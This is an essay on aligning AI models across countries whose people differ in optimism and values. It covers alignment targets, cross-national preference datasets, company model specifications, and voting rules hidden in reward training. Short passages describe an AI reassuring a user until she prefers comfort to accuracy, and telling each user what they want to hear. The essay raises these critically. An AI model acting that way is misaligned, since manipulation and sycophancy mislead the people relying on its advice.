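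The most capable AI models make this problem much worse, because one that escaped human control, or helped somebody make a biological weapon, could kill people anywhere. Even if nine out of ten people in one country felt hopeful about such a model, they couldn't consent to the risk for people in other countries. They wouldn't have consented for themselves either, since they only answered a question about what they expected and had no chance to refuse the risk.

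Caution can also harm people abroad. If a company withdraws its medical chatbot everywhere because it fears lawsuits in rich countries, Akinyi loses 3, and nobody asked her either. Someone who cares only about total welfare would count her loss as much as an equal harm that the withdrawal prevents, while someone who thinks it is worse to impose a risk on people than to fail to help them would give her loss less weight.

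### What each alignment target makes of the gap

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 papers on human values and reports that most never define values and rely on preferences instead. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes several possible targets for AI alignment, and how to treat the optimism gap depends heavily on which target is chosen.

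A model aligned with instructions would do what each mother asked, so differences in optimism would hardly matter. Gabriel objects that a model can follow instructions too literally, as King Midas found when everything he touched turned to gold. Akinyi might ask what dose of a medicine to give and get the correct dose, even though the medicine is the wrong one. A model that followed her intention to make her child better would avoid that mistake, but Akinyi may also form a bad intention because she has misunderstood the illness. And when she hasn't said how cautious she wants the advice to be, the model falls back on the developer's default.

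A model could instead infer people's preferences from what they do. Akinyi asks the chatbot about illnesses every week and Marit never does, so the model might infer that Kenyans like medical advice from AI and Norwegians don't. Gabriel points out that many sets of preferences can explain the same behaviour. Akinyi may ask only because she has no doctor. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people also form some of their preferences by using AI. A model could therefore satisfy people's preferences by changing what they want. If the chatbot keeps telling Akinyi that everything is fine, she may come to prefer reassurance to accuracy.

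A further problem is that the usual mathematical argument for adding up preferences across people requires everyone to have the same beliefs, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note. People who disagree about AI's prospects have different beliefs. The argument is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi: if the AI and all the people have the same beliefs and maximise expected utility, and the AI prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does, then the AI's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs, U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ.

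For example, suppose a patient and a pharmacist vote on whether their village should get a medical chatbot. The patient gains 2 if it proves accurate and loses 3 if it doesn't. The pharmacist loses 3 if it proves accurate, because customers stop asking her for advice, and gains 2 if it doesn't, because they come back trusting her more. The patient thinks the chatbot is 80% likely to prove accurate, and the pharmacist thinks 20%. Each therefore expects to gain 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1, and both vote for it. But whether or not the chatbot proves accurate, one of them gains 2 and the other loses 3, so together they lose 1.

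A model aligned with informed preferences would avoid this, because it would follow what people would want if they knew the facts. Any part of the optimism gap that comes from mistaken forecasts would disappear. The rest would remain, since Marit and Akinyi could both know the chatbot's exact accuracy and still give opposite answers. Gabriel adds that being well informed doesn't make people good, so the model would still need limits on what it will help them do. The developer also has to guess what people would want if they knew more, and a developer in San Francisco could easily assume that Akinyi has the same hopes and fears as people there.

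Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise the further difficulty that people's values can change without their learning any new facts. If Akinyi gradually came to care more about comfort and less about bluntness, there might be no sense in which either preference was the informed one.

If the target were people's interests, the developer would look at what keeps children healthy, and optimism would matter only as a clue to people's circumstances. Gabriel thinks people disagree less about interests than about many other moral questions, since nearly everyone counts health, food and education as interests. But interests conflict. The antibiotics that might help Akinyi's child could harm a stranger's child, and knowing what is good for each child doesn't settle how to weigh their interests against each other.

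Gabriel favors a set of moral principles, which can combine the other targets. For instance, a model might follow instructions unless doing so would hurt somebody. Gabriel argues that even if a philosopher discovered the true moral theory, reasonable people would still disagree about it, so developers should look for principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair.

Human rights are one possible source, because people from many traditions already endorse them. But the rights with the most support are protections against things like violence, which give a chatbot little guidance on how to answer a question about a fever. The right to health care would give it more guidance but has less support. Existing codes of AI ethics aren't a good substitute, because a review of 84 of them, cited by Gabriel, found that Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were under-represented.

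Gabriel also considers what people would choose behind the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which they don't know who they will turn out to be. Someone equally likely to be Marit or Akinyi would expect to gain (−1 + 3) / 2 = 1 if the chatbot replaced whatever each of them has now, and (0 + 3) / 2 = 1.5 if it sent Marit to the doctor and advised only Akinyi. She would therefore choose the second option. Gabriel suggests that people behind the veil might also insist that AI benefit the worst-off most. Akinyi's needs would then count for more than Marit's because Akinyi is worse off, and they would count just as much if she were a pessimist.

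*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) argues that Gabriel's definition of values is too vague to put into practice. It instead defines values as the criteria people use when they choose, leaving out those that are only a means to something else. For Akinyi, one of these might be facing the truth about her child's illness.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think an AI system should meet the standards of its role, such as that of a good assistant, and that preferences are only evidence of what those standards should be. A good assistant admits what it doesn't know, leaves hard choices to the person it is helping, and won't harm others on that person's behalf. Raters already judge models partly this way, because developers ask them whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they personally want it. The optimism gap would then be evidence about what a good medical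 adviser has to do in each country. *Positive Alignment* (2026) takes a similar view and adds that the standards of a role may sometimes override what a user prefers.

People will still disagree about what a role requires. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate the standards, but a village without a clinic has very little bargaining power against a large AI company. They leave open what would make such an agreement fair. If it is enough for both sides to gain, the company could offer Akinyi a chatbot worth 5.1, barely better than nothing. If the standards must be ones that nobody could reasonably reject, she could object that a chatbot worth 8 would cost the company only a little more. Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, suggest basing the principles on impartial deliberation, which should reduce the company's advantage.

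Even principles that everyone accepts don't settle every case. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) cites research showing that in a substantial share of the comparisons raters make, the principles conflict or don't favour either answer, so raters have to use their own judgement. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) gives a medical example in which a rater's preferred answer depends on how highly she ranks reducing the patient's anxiety against other principles. Marit and Akinyi could agree to every principle the developer wrote down, and whether the chatbot was blunt or soothing would still depend on who the raters were.

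## Preference data: whose views models reflect and whom developers have asked

Developers can't tell from people's feelings about AI whether they want a chatbot to be blunt or soothing. To find out, researchers show people several answers to the same request and ask which they prefer. If people in lower-income countries consistently choose different answers from people in rich countries, they want AI to behave differently, but the two groups may differ only in how they feel about the technology if their choices are much the same.

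Developers first asked very few people to make such choices. Anthropic's early preference data from 2022 contains 169,352 comparisons, but 28 people made most of them, as Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) note in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*.

### Early measurements

Researchers can learn whose views a model reflects by giving it an opinion poll. Durmus and colleagues did this in 2023 with GlobalOpinionQA, a set of questions from international surveys, and compared the model's answers with those of people in different countries. Many researchers have since run similar tests, and *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing body of work in which models lean towards Western values.

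Polling a chatbot is a rather indirect way to test it. Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that the values in models' survey answers often differ from those in their ordinary written answers. People's general opinions also don't show what they want a chatbot to do; a devout person, for example, may not want it to add a blessing to a recipe.

PRISM, a dataset released in 2024, contains preferences collected directly from 1,500 English speakers recruited through online work platforms. The participants talked to chatbots and chose between answers from 21 models. They came from 75 countries, but over 40% were from Britain or the United States.

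PRISM's participants also wrote a few sentences on how an AI should behave, which Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*. Of these participants, 49% asked for truthfulness, the only quality that more than a quarter asked for, but they meant different things by it. Some wanted sources or expert consensus, while others wanted to hear every side of an argument. Participants sometimes wanted opposite things. For example, among those who mentioned whether a chatbot should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% didn't.

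People's requests varied somewhat by region, but the differences don't follow income. People in Germanic Europe were 21 points more likely than the comparison group to ask for caution, such as admitting uncertainty. People in the Nordic countries were 19 points more likely to ask for customisation, and Latin Americans were 13 points less likely to ask for truthfulness. The question was open-ended, so people who didn't mention truthfulness may have taken it for granted.

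People may also choose answers that lack the qualities they ask for. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked a random sample of 50 PRISM conversations and found 12 in which the chatbot made factual claims. Nine of the 12 contained at least one error, and in two cases the participant had picked the answer with the most mistakes. Training a model on choices like these could make it less truthful, even though truthfulness was the most common request.

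### Choosing answers in five countries

In the largest direct comparison, Zhang and colleagues at Meta surveyed 15,000 people through the polling company YouGov, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They matched each country's sample to its population on age, gender, education and region.

Each participant saw 20 everyday requests from a pool of 60, such as "Help me talk to my mom", with four possible answers to each. In most cases, the answers differed on one of two dimensions that researchers use to map national values. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to parents, to secular ones. The second runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress tolerance and having a say. Two answers leaned toward opposite ends of the dimension, a third was balanced, and the fourth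 was the default response from Meta's Llama 3.3 model.

In all five countries, people's preferences varied widely around the balanced answer, and the spread was similar in each. Someone who wanted traditional answers could as easily be American as Indian. Zhang and colleagues conclude that, for everyday requests, these values vary a great deal within countries but don't explain differences between them.

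Zhang and colleagues reached that conclusion after excluding every case in which somebody chose Llama's default answer. They had good reason to exclude these cases, because the default usually leaned towards secular or self-expression values, which gave those values two of the four options. But the countries differed considerably in how often people chose the default.

| Country | World Bank income group | Chose the model's default answer |
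|---|---|---|
| United States | High | 61% |
| Italy | High | 53% |
| France | High | 51% |
| Brazil | Upper middle | 45% |
| India | Lower middle | 35% |

This is the clearest sign of an income pattern in how people want models to behave, although five countries are too few to establish one. The pattern is the reverse of the one for excitement about AI, which in the 2025 Google survey was higher in India than in Brazil and much lower in the United States. Indians were the most excited about AI but the least likely to pick the model's default response. Perhaps they are hopeful about what AI could do for them but not especially pleased with how it talks.

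Carelessness can't explain much of the gap. Somebody clicking at random would choose the default 25% of the time. If Indians otherwise had the same preferences as Americans, 72% of their choices would have to be random to lower the figure from 61% to 35%.

Style is harder to rule out. Llama wrote all the answers in English, and professional translators translated them. Llama also wrote the default answer without being told to take a particular perspective, so its tone may have differed from that of the other three. Indians may have been rejecting an answer's style rather than its values. A developer should care about that too, but could fix it by improving the model's Hindi.

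The gap between countries is also small compared with the differences within them. By a rough calculation from the table, country accounts for about 3% of the variation in whether people chose the default. Some of the remaining variation comes from the requests, since the default will have been better for some than for others. Country would therefore explain a larger share of the variation between people. Even in India, people chose the default more often than the other three answers, which averaged about 22% each.

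The mismatch between models and people was much larger than the mismatch between countries. Zhang and colleagues had 21 models answer the same requests and used another model to score the values in the answers. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular and self-expression values. Only 41% of participants had preferences within the models' range. The rest, including many in the United States, wanted answers that were more traditional or more concerned with security than any of the models tended to give.

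When prompted in Hindi, some models moved towards traditional and survival values. When Zhang and colleagues asked a small Llama model to introduce a paper on the importance of Wikipedia, its English answer focused on civic engagement and inclusivity, while its Hindi answer focused on Wikipedia being free and saving time. An Indian who switches languages may therefore get answers that reflect different values. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

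### National values and individual wishes

Values do differ between countries on other subjects. Agarwal and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict from a person's survey answers whether they lived in India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia or Zimbabwe. It was right 89% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The answers came from the Integrated Values Survey, which combines two long-running academic surveys with nationally representative samples.

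A person's values reveal their country reliably, even though people within each country disagree a lot, because small differences on many questions add up. Suppose 60% of people in one country and 40% in another agree with a statement about family duty. Guessing a person's country from that one answer will be right 60% of the time. With 41 unrelated statements that split the same way, guessing the country that most of their answers match will be right about 90% of the time. Yet country accounts for only 4% of the variation in answers to each statement. A chatbot that always gave people in the first country their majority's answer would give 40% of them the wrong one.

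The topic matters too. The survey behind the two value dimensions included questions about God, abortion and national pride, while Zhang and colleagues mostly used requests on topics such as travel and writing. A developer might need to pay more attention to a user's country when she asks about an abortion than when she asks for help with a wedding toast.

Agarwal and colleagues then trained a separate version of a small Llama model for each of their five countries. They trained on made-up requests, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, which other language models had written to match real people's survey responses. In India, Brazil and Japan, 176 people compared answers from different models and tended to judge the retrained models' answers closer to their country's values.

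The evaluators were asked which response was more "typical" of those values, not which one they wanted, and the two can differ. *Whose Norms?* (2026) reports a study in which people said both what they would choose for themselves and what they thought was socially appropriate. The gap between the answers varied by country and was largest in Brazil and South Africa. People also agreed with one another least about situations set in their own country. A developer in California may therefore overestimate how much Brazilians agree with one another, and give them a model that follows norms many of them would rather ignore.

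### What OpenAI and the Collective Intelligence Project asked

OpenAI has tried to compare its Model Spec, the written principles for its models, with public opinion. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions early pilot studies with about 1,000 people. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a fuller attempt, which also involved about 1,000 people, living in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and the others came from countries including Mexico, India, Kenya and the Netherlands. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

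Without reading the Model Spec, participants ranked four answers to each of five to 20 requests on sensitive subjects, gave reasons, and wrote criteria for a good answer. OpenAI had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with the model about 80% of the time. This figure may overstate how well the Model Spec matches people's preferences, because some of the agreement could come from the model's earlier training on data related to human preferences.

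People and the ranking model disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. One might expect countries to differ on these subjects, but OpenAI gave no results by country. Doing so would have been difficult, because about 670 people across 18 countries is an average of 37 per country, which gives a margin of error of around 16 points even if they were a random sample.

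OpenAI adopted some of the changes that participants' answers suggested, postponed others, and set some aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. It was less willing to change the more fundamental rules. The participants never saw the final proposals, so they couldn't say whether OpenAI had understood their answers.

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, covers far more countries in its Global Dialogues, which survey around 1,000 people online about AI roughly every two months. Its *How the World Lives with AI* combines seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. Most of the questions are about trust and use, but a few are about how models should behave. 73% supported actively discouraging children from becoming attached to AI, while 54% thought AI companions were acceptable for lonely adults. The project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* describes the eighth round,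 in which 1,041 people in 64 countries considered how to share the wealth that AI creates.

Those headline figures pool all the countries, but Agnew, the project's research director, reports a sharp cultural divide on one question. About 36% of participants had felt at some point that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious. People in Arabic-speaking regions firmly rejected the idea, while Southern Europeans were more open to it. Income is unlikely to explain the divide, since the Arabic-speaking world includes both very rich and very poor countries.

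*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) compared how readily chatbot users in ten countries attributed human qualities to the chatbot they had talked to. Users tended to do this more in countries culturally further from the United States, with a correlation of 0.52, but with only ten countries, a link of that size could easily be due to chance. Users who see a chatbot as humanlike also don't necessarily want it to be.

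The project calls its participants "a representative sample of the globe", which is generous. Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, measured how closely they match the world's population. Their index is

1 − ½ Σ |p − q|

where *p* is a group's share of the sample and *q* its share of the world's population. Suppose the world had two countries of equal size, and one supplied 90% of the participants. The index would be 1 − ½(0.4 + 0.4) = 0.6, because 40% of the places would have to go to people from the other country to make the sample match.

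The Global Dialogues averaged 0.60 by country. When Hadfield and Konya also accounted for age and gender, the average fell to 0.34, compared with a best possible score of about 0.79 for 1,000 people. Surveys score higher on the index for covering many countries, but how they find people within those countries doesn't affect the score. The World Values Survey, which has much better national samples, scored below 0.22 on the same measure when it covered few countries.

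### What the companies' own documents say

OpenAI limits how far its own products can adapt to a country. The October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* (2025) allowed localisation to change only "guideline" principles, the defaults that yield most easily to context, unless the law required more. A version of ChatGPT for Indonesia could therefore adopt Indonesian manners. It could also drop a more basic rule if Indonesian law required it, but not just because most Indonesians disliked the rule, so the government could change more of the model's behaviour than a majority of citizens could.

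OpenAI encouraged businesses that build on its models to follow these principles but didn't require it, so a Kenyan company could give its health chatbot different defaults. This helps users only where some business finds it worthwhile to build such a chatbot.

OpenAI keeps revising its Model Spec. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents projects like collective alignment as a way for the public to help shape it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an August 2026 update that added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits, which many of PRISM's participants would have welcomed. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists another update in late October, with clearer guidance on personalisation and human intent.

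Anthropic relies more on its model's judgement. Its first constitution for Claude was a list of separate principles. According to Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, these drew on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and one was to prefer the answer least likely to offend "a non-western audience". That principle treats most of the world as a single audience and leaves the model to guess what would offend it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found only one public consultation on the constitution, and it was limited to Americans.

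Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) replaced the list. It aims to give Claude the values, knowledge and wisdom to be safe and beneficial "across all circumstances". In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic argues that a model can judge unfamiliar situations well only if it understands the reasons for a rule.

This could suit users whose circumstances the developer didn't foresee, such as a mother with no doctor to take her child to. Understanding the reasons helps less where people disagree about what good judgement is. If half of a country's users want a grieving person to hear about faith and the other half don't, Claude has to lean one way when it knows nothing about the person, and its training will influence which way.

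Anthropic has also begun to survey the general public. Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, whom YouGov recruited from its online panel in late 2025. Unlike the company's interviews with Claude users, this survey included people who don't use AI. Anthropic writes its model's values itself, but only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 43% for independent experts.

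The survey also found that Americans with postgraduate degrees were nearly 10 points more likely to worry about job losses than those with a high school education or less. This finding fits the exposure and status explanations better than most of the earlier surveys, in which professionals tended to worry less than other workers.

When Anthropic discusses what the survey results will change, it points to its policy proposals, which include compulsory independent safety tests and government power to block dangerous systems, but it names no change to how Claude behaves. Most of the questions were about AI's place in society, so the answers would be little help in rewriting Claude's constitution. The company plans to extend the survey beyond the United States. It described its earlier interviews as a way to learn what "AI going well" means to people who already use AI, which is different from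 asking them how Claude should answer.

### Who is missing

People who don't use AI have had the least say. They seldom join the platforms where researchers look for participants, and they can't rate a product they have never used. But a model's defaults can affect them. For example, a nurse may use a chatbot to help choose medicine for a farmer who has no phone, and the farmer might have views on how cautious the chatbot should be.

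Speakers of smaller languages are nearly as hard to find in the data. Only 1% of PRISM's comparisons were in a language other than English. Zhang and colleagues followed their survey with a larger dataset for Meta, Community Alignment, in which 3,603 people made 233,319 comparisons. Of those comparisons, 66% are in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi. But the dataset covers the same five countries as the survey, none of which is low-income or in Africa. About half of the Indians in the survey chose to read the answers in English, which only a minority of Indians speak.

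This is partly because the people whose preferences are least known are also the hardest to recruit. Agarwal and colleagues wanted people in Malaysia and Zimbabwe to judge their retrained models, but Prolific, the platform they used, had too few participants in either country.

Developers do use the choices of paid raters. Meta paid raters on Community Alignment between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. They could write their own requests and explain their choices, but their job was to pick the best of four answers, not to decide what rules the model should follow. When OpenAI trained an early chat model, InstructGPT, it asked raters to consider whether answers were helpful, honest and harmless. As Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out, it then reduced their judgements to a single score. A rater who thought "harmless" meant something different in Manila had no way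 to teach the model that difference.

Raters also can't choose an answer that nobody offers them. When Zhang and colleagues generated sets of four answers to a request in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included an answer that leaned traditional, and 30% included one that leaned towards security. A bereaved user who wanted a reply that mentioned her faith would usually have had to choose a secular one, and the developer would have recorded that as her preference. Asking the model for four answers with "diverse values" raised the figures to 60% and 53%, and Meta used this method to collect Community Alignment.

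## Ways for developers to handle the difference

Even if developers had better data on preferences, people would still want different things. To turn people's answers into a default, a developer has to decide how much each answer counts, and that decision alone can change the result.

Suppose a user describes an illness to a chatbot. 35% of the 1.3 billion people in higher-income countries want the chatbot to name a specific diagnosis, as do 70% of the 6.7 billion people in the rest of the world. The remaining people in both groups want it to send the user to a doctor. If every person counts equally, support for a diagnosis is (0.35 × 1.3 + 0.70 × 6.7) / 8, or 64%. The table compares this with three other ways of counting. The percentages of people who want a diagnosis and the weights in the table are invented.

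| What counts equally | Weight of higher-income countries | Want a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Each person | 16% | 64% |
| Each country | 30% | 60% |
| Each user | 50% | 53% |
| Each dollar of revenue | 80% | 42% |

The majority view reverses once higher-income countries have more than 57% of the weight. Each way of assigning that weight has some justification and an obvious flaw. Weighting by population includes people who will never use the model. Weighting by users leaves out people it affects indirectly, such as a farmer whose nurse consults it. Weighting countries equally gives an Icelander thousands of times the say of an Indian. Weighting by revenue reflects who pays for the model, but gives the most say to the people who have the most doctors.

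A developer may also set the weights by accident. If it hires 60% of its raters in higher-income countries and counts them all equally, support comes out at 49%. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) shows that changing who rates the answers, or how developers combine conflicting ratings, changes the resulting model.

Giving every rater an equal vote isn't always right either. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers might want to give experienced raters more weight. A doctor's opinion should count for more on whether a diagnosis is correct, but it is less clear that it should count for more on whether a mother who has no doctor should be told the diagnosis.

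Even the 64% majority would leave about 2.9 billion people with a default they don't want.

### The voting rule inside training

Pooling raters' choices to train a chat model has much the same effect as holding an election. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the usual reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda score is the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers.

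Suppose 60% of raters prefer an answer that names the likely illness, and 40% prefer a cautious one. The model then writes a third answer, a wordier version of the cautious one, which everybody likes slightly less than the original. The answer that names the illness beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 60%. The cautious answer wins 40% of the time against that answer and 100% against its wordier copy, so its average is 70%. If the model is trained on these averages, it learns to be cautious because it happened to write a second version of the cautious answer.

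Conitzer and colleagues warn that this problem matters for chatbots, which often produce near-copies of the same answer. Borda count also tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over answers that many love and some hate. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) mentions the classic complaint that this rewards blandness.

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give any answer any score, so real training follows Borda count only roughly. Halpern and colleagues add that many developers first take a majority vote among the raters of each pair. Training then ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win instead. In the example, the answer that names the illness wins both its contests and comes first. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that training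 also follows the majority if only one rater judges each pair. Whether a mother gets a diagnosis could therefore depend on how an engineer prepared the data.

Comparisons also show which answer people prefer but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom are well off. Most users would rather not read about Pell Grants, US government aid for poorer students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. This saves the majority a little time, but some poorer students never find out how they could afford college.

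The same thing could happen to Akinyi, the mother in rural Kenya who has no doctor within reach. In the earlier example, she gained 3 from relying on a chatbot, while Marit, who lives an hour from a doctor in Norway, lost 1. If 70% of raters are like Marit and 30% are like Akinyi, most will vote against a direct diagnosis, even though it brings an average gain of 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 3 = 0.2. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. They also warn against the opposite mistake of catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences.

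### One default for everyone

A developer could keep a single default but openly choose the voting rule used to set it. Everyone would get the same model, outsiders could test it once instead of country by country, and nobody would have to reveal where they live. Conitzer and colleagues suggest having a panel rank the answers to each request, combining the rankings by a stated rule, and training on the result. A developer could also train a model to predict how different kinds of people would rate an answer, then combine the predictions in proportion to the population. That could make up for a shortage of Kenyan raters, though the predictions for Kenyans would be poor if the developer had asked very few of them.

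Critics object that a single default erases legitimate disagreement. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) notes that people often call averaging "democratic" even though it hides differences between groups. Recruiting more varied raters isn't enough to prevent this because, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out, it changes who votes without fixing the voting rule's flaws.

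A single default doesn't have to follow the average. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of formulas that range from maximising average benefit to maximising the benefit of whoever does worst. If the model sends everyone to a doctor, Marit gets 9 and Akinyi gets 5. If it diagnoses them both and they rely on its answer, each gets 8. With 80% of the weight on people like Marit, sending everyone to a doctor has the higher average, at 8.2 compared with 8. Under a rule that maximises the benefit of whoever does worst, diagnosis is the better default whatever the weights, because it raises the lowest score from 5 to 8. This works only if a 5 means the same for one person as for another, which Sorensen and colleagues recognise may not be true.

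Pooling does worse on another common request. Ana, who answers calls in Manila for an American bank, asks a chatbot, "Will AI take my job?" If most people in the world feel hopeful about AI, their hope is almost no evidence about the future of call centres. Optimism combines a forecast with a value judgment, and a vote can't make the forecast correct. Developers could reasonably use pooled preferences to decide how long the answer is or how gently it delivers bad news, but they should take the forecast from labour data.

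Raters can also manipulate a default that is set by pooling their ratings. Conitzer and colleagues imagine someone who would honestly rate an answer 3 out of 10 when two others rate it 6. By giving it 0 instead, she lowers the average from 5 to 4. Using the median, the middle rating, would prevent this, because it stays at 6 either way. A government or company that wanted a more cheerful chatbot could organise many raters to exaggerate like this, and a median wouldn't stop them if they made up more than half of the panel.

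### Answers that match the spread of opinion

A model could reflect disagreement instead of settling it, by giving each answer as often as people in some population would. Sorensen and colleagues call such a model "distributionally" pluralistic. Conitzer and colleagues consider this approach somewhat fair for controversial questions, because any single answer leaves something out.

If a chatbot gave each answer as often as people favor it, Akinyi's answers would vary by chance. If 64% of people want a diagnosis, she would get one 64% of the time, and otherwise the chatbot would tell her to see a doctor when none is available. Ana would hear that her job was safe or doomed depending on when she asked. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that such a model would also repeat harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, and that it is unclear whose opinions a general chatbot should match.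 They recommend the approach mainly for tasks such as simulating a survey, where the purpose is to match a population.

Their "Overton" pluralism is more useful for advice. It puts all the reasonable views into one answer, and is named after the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society considers acceptable. Ana could learn why some economists expect AI to replace call-centre staff, that AI suggestions have helped new staff solve more problems, and which signs at her company would be worrying. Akinyi needs a list of possible illnesses, with how likely each is and which symptoms are dangerous, rather than a survey of opinions on whether chatbots should practise medicine.

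The main risk is false balance, in which a fringe view gets as much space as a well-supported one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has, but they cite other researchers who found that models at the time struggled to do this.

Ordinary alignment training may move models' answers further from those of the public. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to international survey questions with those of real people, using a measure on which 0 means that the two sets of answers are identical. Before alignment training, Google's Gemma model scored 0.33 for Japan and 0.36 for the United States. Afterwards, the scores rose to 0.51 and 0.52. A simple method may be enough to restore some variety, since *VITAL* (2025) found that on health questions, prompting a model worked better than a more complex method designed for pluralism.

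*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) notes that a model can also reflect the whole range of opinion while telling each person what they want to hear. Suppose Ana sounds anxious and the chatbot agrees that her job is doomed, but it tells her brother, who sells AI courses, that AI will create plenty of work. Together, the two answers match the spread of public opinion, but neither person has learned anything. The paper proposes judging a model within each conversation, by whether it states the limits of its view, points out conflicts between values, and changes its position only for good reasons.

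### Defaults that vary by place or user

Marit and Akinyi need different answers, so it makes sense to give them different defaults. Sorensen and colleagues call a model "steerable" if it can faithfully adopt a particular perspective or set of values. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, go further, arguing that adapting to context is part of competence. For instance, a chatbot can't say whether a contract is enforceable without knowing which country's law applies, and it isn't neutral to assume American law applies.

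However, a person's country is a crude guide to what they need. Suppose 60% of people in a lower-income country can reach a doctor. A national default designed for people who can't would be wrong for most people there. Adjusting answers to a country's typical values is cruder still. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad categories hide differences among the people they describe. A model that treats Kenyans as hopeful about AI or Indians as traditional would often be wrong about the person using it.

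When giving medical advice, the model can simply ask, "Can you get to a doctor today?" The answer is more informative than the user's nationality, and people in both India and the United States have said they would rather an agent ask about their culture than guess. Asking takes longer, so in an emergency the model should give the urgent advice first.

Developers could also group people by their feedback rather than their nationality. Conitzer and colleagues compare building several systems to friends splitting up when they can't agree on a restaurant. Each country could build a system from its own citizens' feedback, or developers could collect everyone's feedback first and then look for groups who want similar things. The second method fits the evidence better, since preferences about everyday answers vary much more within countries than between them. Conitzer and colleagues also warn that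 having many systems could divide people needlessly and that the systems could come into conflict with one another.

The answer to Ana's question should depend on her occupation and her country's labour market, because they affect her chances of keeping her job, but not on her country's general mood about AI. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) sets a similar rule for its own consumer products, whose local versions may change the language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". That rule may not be strict enough here, because tone is a large part of what Ana takes from the answer. For example, "Most call-centre tasks are automatable, but new roles may appear" and "New roles may appear, but most call-centre tasks are automatable" present the same facts in different tones.

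National versions also raise the question of who speaks for a nation. OpenAI offers governments customised versions of ChatGPT for their citizens, along with help building data centres, so governments are its customers as well as its regulators. eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* describes a report by the news site Semafor on a planned version for the United Arab Emirates. One person involved said a key goal was for this version to "project a political line consistent with the monarchy's". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products*, the local partner, G42, is led by the president's brother, who is also the national security adviser.

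People in the Emirates are among the most excited about AI in online surveys, but that doesn't show they want a chatbot that repeats the monarchy's views. No survey of AI optimism measures that, though a government could still cite the results as evidence that people want its chatbot.

In all countries, OpenAI forbids uses such as mass surveillance and persecution. The Emirati reports also say that the standard ChatGPT would stay available. In its own consumer products, OpenAI promises to tell users when it has left something out for legal reasons, what kind of information is missing, and why. Because this promise covers only those products, a version run by a government's partner might have to respect only the broader prohibitions.

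### A common floor with variation above it

Companies could also use varying defaults as an excuse to give poorer people a worse product. If 70% of people in lower-income countries want a diagnosis, a company might release a medical chatbot there that is too inaccurate to sell in Europe, and say it is respecting local preferences. But Akinyi wants a diagnosis because she has no doctor, and she has never said she will accept a higher error rate than Marit would.

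A common floor would prevent this by setting minimum standards for everyone and allowing variation only above them. Kazeev and Phan propose that developers train models to be competent, within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Within those limits, models could adapt freely on matters such as language and manners, and on real trade-offs such as family duty against personal independence. They argue that developers should keep some majority preferences out of models entirely, and they find such preferences in richer countries too. For instance, 68% of Europeans agree that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services.

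One could object that this floor is a product of Western culture. Kazeev and Phan concede that any defence of it comes from some tradition, but argue that each part can be tested against something other than public opinion. One can check a diagnosis against what the patient turned out to have, and a model's stated confidence against the probabilities it calculates internally.

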